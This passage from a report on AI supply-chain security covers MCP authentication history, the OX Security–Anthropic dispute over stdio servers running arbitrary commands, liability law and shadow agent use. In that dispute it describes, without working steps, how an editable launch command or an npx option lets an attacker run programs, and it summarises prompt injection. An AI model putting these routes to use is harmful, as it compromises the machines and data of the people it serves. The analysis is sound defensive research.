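AI marketplaces fit Akerlof's model only partly. Most skills and many models are free, so a careful publisher loses time instead of money, and gains few extra users. The ClawHavoc campaign gave users reason to doubt what ClawHub offered, but the site's catalogue still grew roughly sixfold between mid-February 2026, soon after the campaign, and the end of May. Buyers in Akerlof's model know the average quality of what is on sale, but people who install skills may overestimate it, as the users in Digregorio and colleagues' survey did when a "safe mode" label reassured them. When buyers are overconfident, the market can keep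 growing, so sellers don't face pressure from lost sales.

Akerlof also noted that when a seller offers good quality, the reward goes mainly to sellers as a group rather than to that seller. A marketplace operator can capture more of that reward because its reputation depends on the average quality of what it hosts. That would explain why operators such as Hugging Face and ClawHub have paid for scanning that few individual publishers would have bought.

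### Why platforms ship first

Operators have another reason to put off security at the start. Many technology products have network effects, meaning that each user benefits more as others adopt the product. A tool server is more useful if many agents can connect to it, and an agent is more useful if it can reach many servers. Anderson adds that software costs a lot to create and almost nothing to copy, and that switching is expensive for users. Together these features tend to produce one dominant firm, so releasing a product early can matter more than finishing it before release.

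Anderson therefore calls the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many such markets. Security can also drive away the outside developers a new platform needs. He gives the example of Windows, where compulsory access controls would have made applications harder to write, so leaving users to deal with the security problems made it easier to attract developers.

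Anderson and Moore predict that platform owners will ignore security while they are building their position, then add too much of it once they have captured the market, in order to lock customers in.

### How signing and verifying can both stay at zero

Network effects can also hold back the adoption of a safeguard. Publishers gain little from signing their work if nobody checks the signatures, and users gain little from a checking tool if nobody signs.

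Suppose, again with invented numbers, that signing costs a publisher 10 and brings a benefit of 40 if every user verifies. Verifying costs a user 5 and brings a benefit of 20 if every publisher signs. Each side's benefit is proportional to the share of the other side that takes part.

| Share of the other side taking part | Publisher's net gain from signing | User's net gain from verifying |
|---|---|---|
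| 0% | −10 | −5 |
| 10% | −6 | −3 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | +10 | +5 |
| 100% | +30 | +15 |

Everyone would be better off if everyone took part, but the first publisher to sign loses 10 and the first user to verify loses 5, so neither starts. A campaign that persuades a tenth of each side will fail because both groups will still lose and give up. Above 25%, adoption keeps growing without help.

A registry can break the deadlock by requiring publishers to sign, as Maven Central does, but users may still not verify the signatures. Similarly, European manufacturers now produce far more SBOMs than their customers use. Tools can also lower the share of publishers that must sign before verifying is worthwhile. If a loading library verified signatures automatically and cut the user's cost from 5 to 0.5, that share would fall to 2.5%.

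Another way out is to give the first adopters a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone else. Anderson and Moore cite SSH and IPsec, which protect connections between computers. A company could use either inside its own network, so each could spread one company at a time. Fax machines spread the same way, since companies first bought them to link their own offices. A company could do the same for models by signing the weights in its own storage and verifying them before they run, as Kliukovkin proposes for KServe. It would get protection from an intruder on the first day, even if no other company signed its models.

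### Authentication in the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 without a standard way for a server to check who was connecting. The first Model Context Protocol specification (2024) stated that authentication and authorization (deciding what a user may do) were not yet part of the core protocol. In the meantime, clients and servers could agree on their own arrangements.

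The designers knew the feature was missing, since they named it and asked for help adding it. Agnost AI, a company that writes about the protocol, calls the gaps "conscious decisions to ship a minimal, working protocol fast". That is an outsider's reading, but it matches the specification.

There was also a partial technical excuse for omitting a login. AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2* describes early users downloading servers and running them on their own computers, where a login would have added little. But according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), the March 2025 revision replaced an earlier method of connecting over the web, so the protocol's first version already allowed remote servers.

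That revision also added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. The framework arrived four months after launch, whereas npm took seven years to offer even an optional two-factor login. But a rule in a specification doesn't protect anyone until developers implement it. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) still described the June 2025 rules as more widely implemented than the November 2025 rules. The Model Context Protocol authorization rules from that period required servers to reject access tokens issued for a different service, but authorization itself remained optional.

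In July 2026 the maintainers tightened the rules again. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) described the new version as closer to how companies already use OAuth. Among other changes, a client may no longer use its credentials with any authorization server except the one that issued them (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2026).

The first half of Anderson and Moore's prediction fits this history well, but the second half, that companies would use security to lock customers in, doesn't. The protocol's designers adopted an open standard, and in December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* reports.

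### Who should stop a dangerous command?

A dispute between Anthropic and the security company OX Security tests the theory on a safeguard that would have been harder to add. An application can start an MCP server on the same computer by running a command from its settings. The two then exchange messages through standard input and output (stdio). The protocol's official software kits run whatever command the application passes. If the application lets a stranger edit the command, perhaps through an unprotected web page, the stranger can run any program on the machine.

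OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that its researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms this way. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own security tool, adds that the command runs even if it doesn't start an MCP server, because the check comes afterwards. OX estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. It also cites 150 million downloads, but these include many applications that never let an outsider change the setting.

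OX reported the problem to Anthropic in January 2026 and published its findings in April. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic replied, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". OX told SecurityWeek that the current implementation "places the entire burden of security on the downstream developer".

OX wanted the software kits to start only servers on a fixed list, to block high-risk commands, and to make developers switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before using commands that can vary. It also wanted marketplaces to verify who wrote each server. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic declined all of this and instead added a recommendation to use stdio adapters with caution.

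Anderson and Moore cite the legal principle that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk, which could help settle the argument. OX has a strong case that a change at the source is more efficient, because one change to the official kits would reach every project that updates, whereas separate repairs depend on hundreds of teams. If 200 projects each had a hypothetical 95% chance of filtering commands correctly, about ten would still get it wrong. OX's list of ten affected products showed only three as patched.

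Anthropic's position also has some merit, because stdio is meant to run programs. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* points out that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and warns that stdio is not a sandbox. The software kit can't distinguish a command from the computer's owner from one sent by a stranger, but the application often can.

One of OX's best examples supports both sides. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, had restricted which commands users could enter, but OX bypassed the restriction in one step with an option of npx, a standard program for running npm packages. This shows that application developers can fail even when they try. But many MCP servers start through npx, so a list of approved commands in the official kits would have the same weakness if it allowed npx, and would break many servers if it didn't.

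Requiring developers to turn on the dangerous mode explicitly is easier to defend. It would take them one line of code and make them notice the risk, and the maintainers of the kits are best placed to add the requirement. Without it, responsibility tends to fall on the person least able to judge the risk. LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for AI applications, told OX that checking input was the application author's job. Cursor replied that users have to approve changes to the settings file. Cantina, another security company, notes that the protocol's guidance also calls for explicit consent before a local server runs. Microsoft's long reliance on warnings about Word macros suggests that a consent button gives little protection.

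The incentive theory would predict Anthropic's refusal, because a stricter default would burden the developers whose support made the protocol a standard, while much of the benefit would go to users of other companies' products. But an engineer who sincerely thought the design was right would also have refused, so the dispute can't prove that incentives were decisive. It does rule out ignorance as an explanation, at least from January 2026.

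### What breaches cost the companies behind them

How much of the loss a company bears also depends on what happens to it after a breach. SolarWinds suffered more than most. Its shares had lost about 35% of their value by the end of December 2020, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 without any penalty.

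In October 2024, four technology companies that had received SolarWinds' tampered software (Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast) agreed to pay the SEC about $7 million in total for playing down how the breach had affected them. SolarWinds, which had shipped the software, paid the SEC nothing. The difference comes from the law the SEC was enforcing, which concerns honest disclosure and doesn't make a supplier pay for its customers' losses.

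After the breach, SolarWinds redesigned its build process to produce its software in several separate environments and compare the results. This is close to the reproducible-build check that could have exposed the attack. The nine companies that Williams and Migues studied also knew about the breach, but they had barely started on reproducible builds. Having to pay for the breach seems to have persuaded SolarWinds more than hearing about it persuaded the other companies.

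With Log4Shell, the people who bore the costs were even further removed from those who could have prevented them. Users paid to find and repair affected systems, while the flaw was in code that volunteers had given away. Charging the volunteers would have made no sense, since they had no revenue. The companies that sold products containing Log4j could more easily have funded a review, but each could hope that another would do it.

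The consequences for AI suppliers have varied. In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations. Salesforce cut Drift's connection, and in September Salesloft temporarily took Drift offline. The breach quickly hurt Salesloft too, because Drift depended on a much larger company that could shut it out within days.

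The Model Context Protocol met no such pressure. About three months after OX published its findings, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems account for many of these downloads, so the figure isn't a count of satisfied users, but the total shows no sign that OX's report drove developers away.

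### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will increase some suppliers' share of the loss. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

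Weak cybersecurity can make a product defective, and a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control. It can't avoid liability because a criminal exploited the flaw, and it can't exclude liability by contract. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable for a defect in that software, so it has a reason to check its components.

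The Directive will still not cover most of the losses in recent supply-chain attacks. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. Property and data used purely for professional purposes are excluded. A family might have a claim if a defective AI agent destroyed its photographs, but a company would not if a malicious release of LiteLLM leaked its cloud passwords. Online marketplaces are liable only in limited circumstances, such as when they appear to be the seller.

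In the invented example above, the publisher bore 5% of the loss and needed to bear more than 10% before the safeguard was worth paying for. If the Directive made the publisher liable for another 3%, its share would rise to 8%, which is still too little to justify the safeguard. The new rules should matter most for consumer products that can hurt people or destroy their data, and least for the developer tools that attackers have targeted most often.

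### Is early openness worth the cost?

Delaying security doesn't necessarily harm a company's users. If Anthropic had spent another year on the Model Context Protocol, developers might have built dozens of incompatible connections in the meantime, each with its own flaws. A common standard also lets maintainers improve security for everyone at once, as they did with authorization.

This argument depends on how easily someone can add the safeguard later. Leaving out authentication did little harm while most servers ran locally, and the maintainers could add it without breaking those servers. Changing how stdio starts a program is harder now because, according to flyingpenguin, more than 32,000 code repositories depend on the protocol's official kits and related projects. A platform should restrict a default before thousands of people rely on it, but that is also when it has the most to gain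 from leaving the default open.

Large customers can force suppliers to improve their security without any new law. When attackers stole data about some users of OpenAI's developer service from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, in November 2025, OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and announced stricter security requirements for its other suppliers. A small company has much less power over a supplier, though its users benefit if a large customer gets the supplier to improve. ENISA's survey suggests that few buyers have so far used this power to get component lists.

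Some vendors also compete on security. AIR Security runs a screened marketplace, and NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue. Such competition works better when the buyer can check the claim, as with a signature, than when the buyer is offered a badge or a rating. Anderson describes a system for certifying secure products in which the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, and so had a reason to look for whoever would ask the fewest questions. Companies that sell protection, by contrast, are tempted to make the danger sound worse. By the time OX Security published its findings, it had added detection of risky stdio settings to its product.

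### Telling incentives from ignorance

How developers respond to a change can show whether they didn't know about a safeguard or didn't think it worth the cost.

| What changes | If incentives are the problem | If ignorance is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports the weakness privately | Little happens unless the fix is cheap | The developers fix it soon |
| A law or large customer makes the supplier pay for breaches | The safeguard appears | Little happens until someone explains what to do |
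| A tool makes the safeguard almost free | Developers who already knew about it adopt it | It stays rare until developers hear about it |

If a company verifies the models on its own servers but publishes unsigned ones, it understands the safeguard and has decided that its users' safety isn't worth the extra work.

Private reports are a better test than public breaches of whether knowledge or incentives determine what gets fixed. A public breach both teaches developers about a weakness and threatens their reputation, so either could explain a quick repair. Anthropic received two private reports in the first half of 2026. It fixed the Plugin4Shell flaw, which needed one line of code, within weeks at most. It declined OX's proposals to change the stdio design, which would have altered the way many other people's programs worked. Anthropic knew about both problems, so knowledge can't account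 for the difference. The work and disruption each fix involved might, although Anthropic also disputed that the stdio design was a flaw.

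## Who is responsible for AI components inside organisations

Anthropic could fix one reported weakness and decline to change another because it clearly owned both products. A company that uses someone else's model or plugin often has nobody to make such decisions. A developer may have installed the component without asking, and the security team may not know it is there.

### A package, a model and a plugin enter a company

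Some companies have a good system for ordinary packages. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) summarises a closed discussion among 12 practitioners from nine companies. One company lets developers choose any package but vets it at an "ingestion gate" the first time somebody requests it. It then keeps a copy and uses that for later requests, instead of whatever the public registry offers. It also rescans the packages it uses for malware, known flaws and licence problems.

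Suppose a developer at a company like this is building a customer-service assistant with an ordinary package, a free model from Hugging Face and a plugin for a coding agent.

| Step | Ordinary package | Model | Agent plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Free, so no purchasing review | The same | The same |
| Download | Passes the ingestion gate | Comes straight from the hub | Comes straight from a marketplace or Git repository |
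| Storage | The company keeps the approved copy | Sits in a shared folder or online storage | Sits on the developer's laptop |
| Build | A scanner checks the project's dependency list | Its name is in the program's code, not on that list | Never enters the build, but may help to write the code |
| Deployment | The platform checks the container's signature | The weights often arrive after that check | Runs with the developer's own permissions |
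| Update | A tool proposes the new version for testing | The program may fetch the newest version by itself | The agent may update it automatically |

The company is invented, and few real ones do everything in the second column. Even the security-focused companies that Williams and Migues studied had done little to stop developers from bypassing component vetting.

Purchasing reviews would not help much anyway. In DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a UK government study of 2,112 businesses, only 22% gave security a lot of weight when buying software. Another 38% said it wasn't a major concern because they bought from established companies. Among large businesses, 69% gave it a lot of weight, but fewer than half reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers.

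Organisations most easily lose track of a model at the build step. To find out who used flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues had to search the text of public programs for the models' names. A company that relies on its dependency lists would miss these models.

Some existing rules also make little sense for models. Several companies at the 2024 summit had banned prebuilt binary files, or were trying to, so that all their software would come from a trusted build with a clear origin. A set of weights is a binary file that almost nobody can rebuild, so a company that applied this rule literally could not use any downloaded model. Somebody at the company therefore has to decide which exceptions are acceptable.

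The practitioners agreed unanimously that securing the supply chain for language models should be a priority, but they had not settled basic questions, such as whether a company should keep its own store of models or rely on Hugging Face, which of a model's files its hash should cover, and how to confirm that a model labelled Llama was Meta's. The OpenSSF signing specification offered an answer to the question about hashes seven months later, but a company still needs someone to adopt it.

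### Data scientists and security staff work apart

The most detailed interviews on this subject are a few years old. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, spoke to 21 people who built machine-learning models or prepared data for them. The researchers recruited them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and interviewed each for 90 minutes about adversarial attacks, in which somebody manipulates a model's inputs or training data, or extracts private information from the model.

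Several participants had no contact with their company's security staff. One, who managed data scientists in banking, said the two groups "live in two different sets of worlds". The machine-learning teams were also cut off from each other. Some data scientists didn't know how their data had been collected, and one data engineer didn't know what kind of model the data was for. Several assumed that internal data was safe without knowing whether anyone had checked it. This is a problem because an attacker can poison the data at one stage and the damage may not show until the model is in use.

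Data scientists measured accuracy, while security staff, where involved at all, tested the surrounding network and data systems. Only one participant had checked a model for adversarial weaknesses in advance, and none monitored a running model for attacks.

A company with this structure would also have trouble vetting downloaded models, because the data scientists who know which models are in use work separately from the security staff who know how to judge a supplier. However, Mink and colleagues weren't studying malicious downloads, and people who take freelance work may be more isolated than permanent staff.

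Moving responsibility for AI components to the security team wouldn't be enough by itself. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites an earlier study of 28 organisations in which most incident responders and most machine-learning engineers lacked the skills to secure these systems.

Some newer evidence suggests that the separation persists. In IBM's 2026 study of 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach, only 19% reported coordination between their AI governance and security teams. IBM paid for the study and sells security products, as ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) points out. Respondents could also choose several answers, so the other 81% may include some that coordinate but didn't report it.

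Separate teams can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary developers and security staff also work apart in most large companies. An ingestion gate makes that separation tolerable by checking packages without requiring the two groups to talk.

### Experiments become products without a review

A data scientist who tries ten models in an afternoon has no good reason to seek approval for each, but problems start when one works well and ends up in a product.

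*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) found that developers who build on pre-trained models were generally well aware of what could go wrong, but their practices were often inadequate, especially when they prepared for a project and chose a model. The failures it considered include data leaks and bias as well as security problems. More awareness would probably not help these developers much.

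Ordinary components often get a late review too. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports on a similar discussion, held a year after the first, with ten practitioners from eight organisations. Developers still made most of the choices, and security teams usually stepped in only when a scanning tool reported a problem. This is reasonable for packages with known flaws but works badly for a model the tool hasn't detected.

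Deadlines make an early review less likely. One participant in Mink and colleagues' study said projects left "no time nor energy to develop security defenses". Another, who built forecasts for a government finance department, said a bank would not accept a loss of accuracy, so the security staff would have to adapt. Senior managers, who set the deadlines, may be adding to the pressure. According to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026), top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls, though survey answers are only weak evidence of what executives approve in practice.

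Teams that review AI components before launch may later stop doing so. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with staff at security operations centres, which watch for attacks, about their use of language models. One interviewee expected colleagues to start trusting the tool and then "skip the review, because it's easier". If security staff might do this, a busy product team is unlikely to be more careful.

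All of this is indirect. None of these studies followed a group of prototypes into production and counted how many got a review.

### Employees install agents themselves

Sometimes there is no project to review. When the OpenClaw agent became popular early in 2026, Jason Grad, a technology executive, warned the 20 employees of his startup to keep it off company computers and away from work accounts. He called it "unvetted and high-risk for our environment", according to Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, which quotes Wired. A Meta executive told his team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs.

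The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says that Meta banned the agent. Wired describes only one executive's instruction to his own team. If Meta had no company-wide rule, whether an employee could use OpenClaw depended on who their manager was.

An employee's agent usually works through that employee's accounts, so company records can show its actions as the employee's own. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that people could give OpenClaw more authority than they realised. A skill from a stranger could then use that authority too.

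Most figures on unapproved AI come from companies that sell something related. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) takes its headline figure from Reco, a security vendor. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools, in a survey apparently from PagerDuty, which sells software for managing technical incidents. The survey is also weak evidence about agents, because pasting text into a chatbot can leak data but doesn't give a stranger's plugin access to the company's systems.

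In IBM's 2026 study, 43% of the organisations had a security incident involving unapproved AI, compared with 20% a year earlier. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because IBM (2025) described the earlier figure as the share with a breach due to unapproved AI, and a breach is usually more serious than an incident. Every organisation in both samples had suffered a breach of some kind, so neither figure applies to companies in general.

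Unapproved use is probably common, but nobody has a reliable figure for it. It is also the hardest of these problems to fix by writing a policy, because many of the people doing it already know they are breaking one.

### Nobody owns the approval

Mink and colleagues asked participants who was responsible for protecting their models. One replied, "There's no person as such, responsible for the security". Others named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company, often without knowing whether those people understood machine learning. Only one participant's company had a dedicated team. A few participants did the work without being told to, such as a software engineer who removed private information from a dataset because it seemed right.

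Relying on volunteers for AI security is risky. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that machine-learning security still depends largely on individual practitioners' awareness, which studies have found to be quite low.

Companies that buy access to a model can hand some of the work to the seller. At the March 2025 summit that Lin and colleagues describe, participants mentioned paying for popular models and letting the companies that maintain them handle flaws and licences. By September, others relied on contracts, internal checks and legal approval, but still struggled to decide which models to trust. None of this helps with a free model from an individual on Hugging Face, because there is no seller.

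Cloud providers such as Amazon publish explicit lists of which security tasks belong to them and which belong to the customer. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts this with the approach of AI developers, who often leave security to vague instructions in a prompt or to users who can't fully assess the risks. Microsoft has published a similar division for AI services, but that doesn't settle who inside the customer's company should do the customer's share.

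*SecMLOps* (2026) proposes dividing security duties within an organisation among data scientists, data engineers and the engineers who run models. This could help, but it leaves open who can refuse a model. In the UK survey, someone at a medium-sized business pointed out that a new customer database didn't support two-factor login, but had no power to insist on it, and the business adopted the database anyway.

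The lack of a clear owner is probably the most important of the four causes, because the other three do much less harm when someone has authority over AI components. An owner can set up an approval step that works across teams that never meet, and can require a review when an experiment gets real users. Employees who want an agent also need a place to request one, which a ban doesn't provide.

### What some companies changed

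A few companies have extended their controls to AI. Some at the March 2025 summit allowed only approved language models. One participant suggested keeping models in an internal repository manager such as Artifactory, as is already done with packages. By September, some organisations were blocking or tightly limiting connections to MCP servers by default. Participants in September also discussed letting junior engineers use agents only for tasks that don't change anything.

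Vendors now sell tools for this. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) describes Docker's catalogue of verified MCP servers and a gateway from Microsoft. Agents send their requests through this central gateway instead of directly to each server. The gateway confirms who is asking, limits how often they can ask, blocks forbidden addresses and keeps a log. The company doesn't have to change the agent or the server.

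A gateway can't control traffic that goes around it, so Cloudflare offers a way to find remote MCP servers that employees use without permission. This can miss servers running on employees' laptops, because their messages may never cross the company's network. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, advises companies to start by finding and listing the servers they have. Finding local servers requires inspecting laptops as well as network traffic.

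There is almost no evidence on how well these changes work. The summit summaries do not include incident counts from before and after the changes, and a vendor's description of a gateway shows only what the gateway is designed to do.

The only clear before-and-after figure concerns security work in general. A participant told Lin and colleagues that teams kept agreeing to improvements but not making them, almost always because the business side didn't allow them time. After managers began requiring someone from the business to be in the room when a team chose its commitments, completion rose from 40% to 90%. This is one person's account, without details of how the company measured completion, but it suggests that involving the right person in the decision can achieve more than another training course.

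### Will security teams catch up?

Developers also adopted cloud services and containers faster than security teams could review them, and controls came later. By the 2024 summit, most of the companies built their containers on images from trusted publishers, and some rebuilt every container about once a month. AI components may be at an earlier stage of the same process.

Recent practice with GitHub Actions is encouraging. In September 2025, six months after the tj-actions attack, practitioners described pinning outside actions to exact commits and requiring approval for them. Restrictions on MCP connections also came quickly, less than a year after Anthropic launched the protocol.

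IBM's figures point the other way. They show the share of breached organisations that reported each control.

| Control | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| AI governance framework | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |

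These declines don't prove that any company dropped a control, because IBM studied different organisations each year. The two columns may also measure slightly different things. IBM's 2025 announcement gave the 34% for audits as a share of organisations that already had an AI policy, while the 2026 figure may cover all the organisations studied. Even so, the table is hard to reconcile with rapid progress.

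The UK government's survey has a better sample, and the government has no product to sell. Among businesses that were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it, 24% had security practices for it, 38% planned to introduce them within a year and 31% had no plans. About a third of this group had not finished adopting any AI tools, so the 24% slightly understates the share among businesses already using AI. If every business with a plan carried it out, the share for the whole group would reach 62% by late 2026.

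Catching up will probably be easier for models in products than for agents on laptops. Containers passed through build and deployment systems that somebody already ran, so it was obvious where to add a check and who should add it. Models in products pass through the same systems, but an agent that an employee installs on a laptop doesn't, and a company that has spent years securing its build process may have nothing in place to stop it.

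## How a fast-growing field loses what it learned

A company that has spent years securing its build process may still let employees install agents without any checks. One possible reason is organisational forgetting, which researchers have studied in shipyards, rocket launches and drug companies. This explanation applies to AI developers only if they had once learned the lesson.

### How quickly organisations forget

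Much of the research measures forgetting through production. A factory usually gets faster with experience, so if it is slower after a gap in production, it has probably lost some of what it had learned.

The best-known study is *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), by Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple. They used records from American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship of the Second World War. In their model, a yard's knowledge at the end of month t is

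K(t) = λ × K(t − 1) + q(t)

where q(t) is the yard's output that month and λ is the share of earlier knowledge that survives from one month to the next. They estimated λ at around 0.75. A yard that built nothing for a year would then keep only 0.75¹², or about 3%, of its knowledge.

That estimate is probably much too pessimistic. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used original records from the US National Archives to account for changes in what each yard was building. A yard slows down when it switches to an unfamiliar design, which can look like forgetting. He found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, and possibly none.

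Research on aircraft makers has produced a similar disagreement. By one estimate from 2000, a manufacturer kept 61% of its experience after a year. But the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a study by economists of production costs around strikes at two aircraft makers. Costs rose slightly just before and after a strike, then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had filled in on the production line, so the companies still had people who knew the work.

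Staff turnover can make the loss worse. In *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, Brachet and David (2011) found organizational forgetting at ambulance companies and traced it to both turnover and workers' fading skills.

Another result from the shipyards may be more relevant to AI. Yards that opened later were more productive than the early ones had been at the start, so they had apparently picked up some of what the others had learned. Once running, though, they gained little from what other yards learned later. An agent marketplace that opened in 2025 could likewise have started with most of what npm had learned in fifteen years. Forgetting can't explain why a new organisation didn't do this unless its founders had once known those lessons.

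### Why near misses teach so little

Organisations seem to retain what they learn from failures longer than what they learn from successes. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 orbital launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, organisations still had 89% of what they had learned from failures after a year, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates held for five years, about 56% of the knowledge from failures would remain, compared with less than 1% of the knowledge from successes.

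These percentages come from a statistical model of later launches, not from tests of what people remembered. If engineers redesign a faulty part, launches can stay safer even after everyone has forgotten why the part changed.

Madsen and Desai also found that organisations learn little from near misses. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) gives the example of two space shuttle flights. A piece of insulating foam broke off Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster. The shuttle returned safely, and NASA barely investigated. A few months later, foam struck Columbia during launch. The shuttle was destroyed, its crew of seven died, and investigators recommended 29 changes.

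Many of the warnings about AI supply chains have been near misses or demonstrations, so this research would predict a weak response. ClawHub fits this prediction, since it made automated checks compulsory only after the ClawHavoc campaign. Plugin4Shell fits less well, because Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the flaw although nobody had reported a real attack. A demonstration may have been enough because the fix took only one line of code.

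Even a serious failure may hold an organisation's attention for only a few years. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015) that companies alternate between focusing on safety and on other goals. A serious error pushes them towards safety, but its effect fades, and their renewed focus on other goals leads to the next error.

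A study of 146 drug companies included 48 that had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a drug. Those 48 then applied for fewer patents and did more drug testing, but their caution later declined. In *Never Again… Until Next Time*, Polidoro names complacency as the most common cause of forgetting, ahead of staff turnover and new leadership.

Patent applications are an imperfect measure of a company's priorities, since a company that has just lost a major drug may simply have less money for research. The theory is also hard to test on agent marketplaces because most are too new to have gone through a full cycle. Still, it predicts that ClawHub will come under pressure to relax its checks if a few years pass without another large attack.

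### When a known risk becomes normal

People can also know about a danger and gradually stop seeing it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had escaped through a joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights and tried several repairs. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains.

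Vaughan later worked on the Columbia investigation and found the same pattern. *System Effects* explains why the warnings didn't look alarming at the time. After a flight with damage, the next often had little or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some of the worst incidents were unusual enough that engineers didn't expect them to happen again, and minor damage happened so often that it seemed normal.

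Very little of this is due to ignorance. Vaughan writes that "everyone at the agency knew about the two problems and their histories". New staff could see the danger, but often accepted existing practice once someone explained the reasoning behind it.

Vaughan is also cautious about blaming forgetting. Forgetting could explain why NASA cut the safety staff it had added after Challenger, but by then the White House and Congress had also reduced its budget and given it a space station to build. She concludes that nobody can know how much of the decline was due to forgetting.

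*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a 2025 essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on his blog Embrace The Red, applies Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance to AI agents. Rehberger is mainly concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page. Because a model can't reliably tell these instructions from its user's, he argues that developers should treat its output as untrusted and check it before it causes any action. Many developers skip these checks, which seem less necessary with each month that passes without a disaster. He writes that companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

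Willison (2025), who writes about AI and security, wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm that made headlines. If Madsen and Desai are right about near misses, he had good reason to worry.

Rehberger's argument is plausible for agents' permissions, where a user might begin by reviewing every command and end by letting them all run unreviewed. However, he supports it with examples and doesn't measure how far practice has drifted. The argument also fits a new marketplace poorly, because there were no earlier safeguards to drift from. It fits the pickle format for model files better, because Hugging Face knew about the risk and tolerated it for years.

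### How many people arrived after the lesson

A growing field has another problem even if nobody in it forgets anything. Suppose that N people work in a field when a major breach happens, that the field grows by a share g each year and that nobody leaves. After t years there are N × (1 + g)ᵗ people, of whom only N were there for the breach. The share who arrived later is therefore

1 − (1 + g)⁻ᵗ

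If a field doubles every five years, or grows by about 15% a year, half its members will have arrived after an event that happened five years ago, and three-quarters after one that happened ten years ago. The programmer Robert C. Martin has argued that half of all programmers have less than five years' experience.

Departures raise newcomers' share further. If a tenth of the original members still in the field leave each year, and the field still doubles in five years, 59% of the original members remain at the end and newcomers make up about 70% of the field.

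GitHub's account numbers give a rough idea of how fast software development has grown. According to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), the site took nearly three years to grow from 50 million accounts to 100 million, which it reached in 2023. By 2025 it had more than 180 million, including more than 36 million added that year. The table uses these figures to estimate how many accounts were created after each of three supply-chain attacks.

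| Attack | Accounts around that time | Share of 2025 accounts opened later |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds becomes public, December 2020 | Somewhat over 50 million | About 70% |
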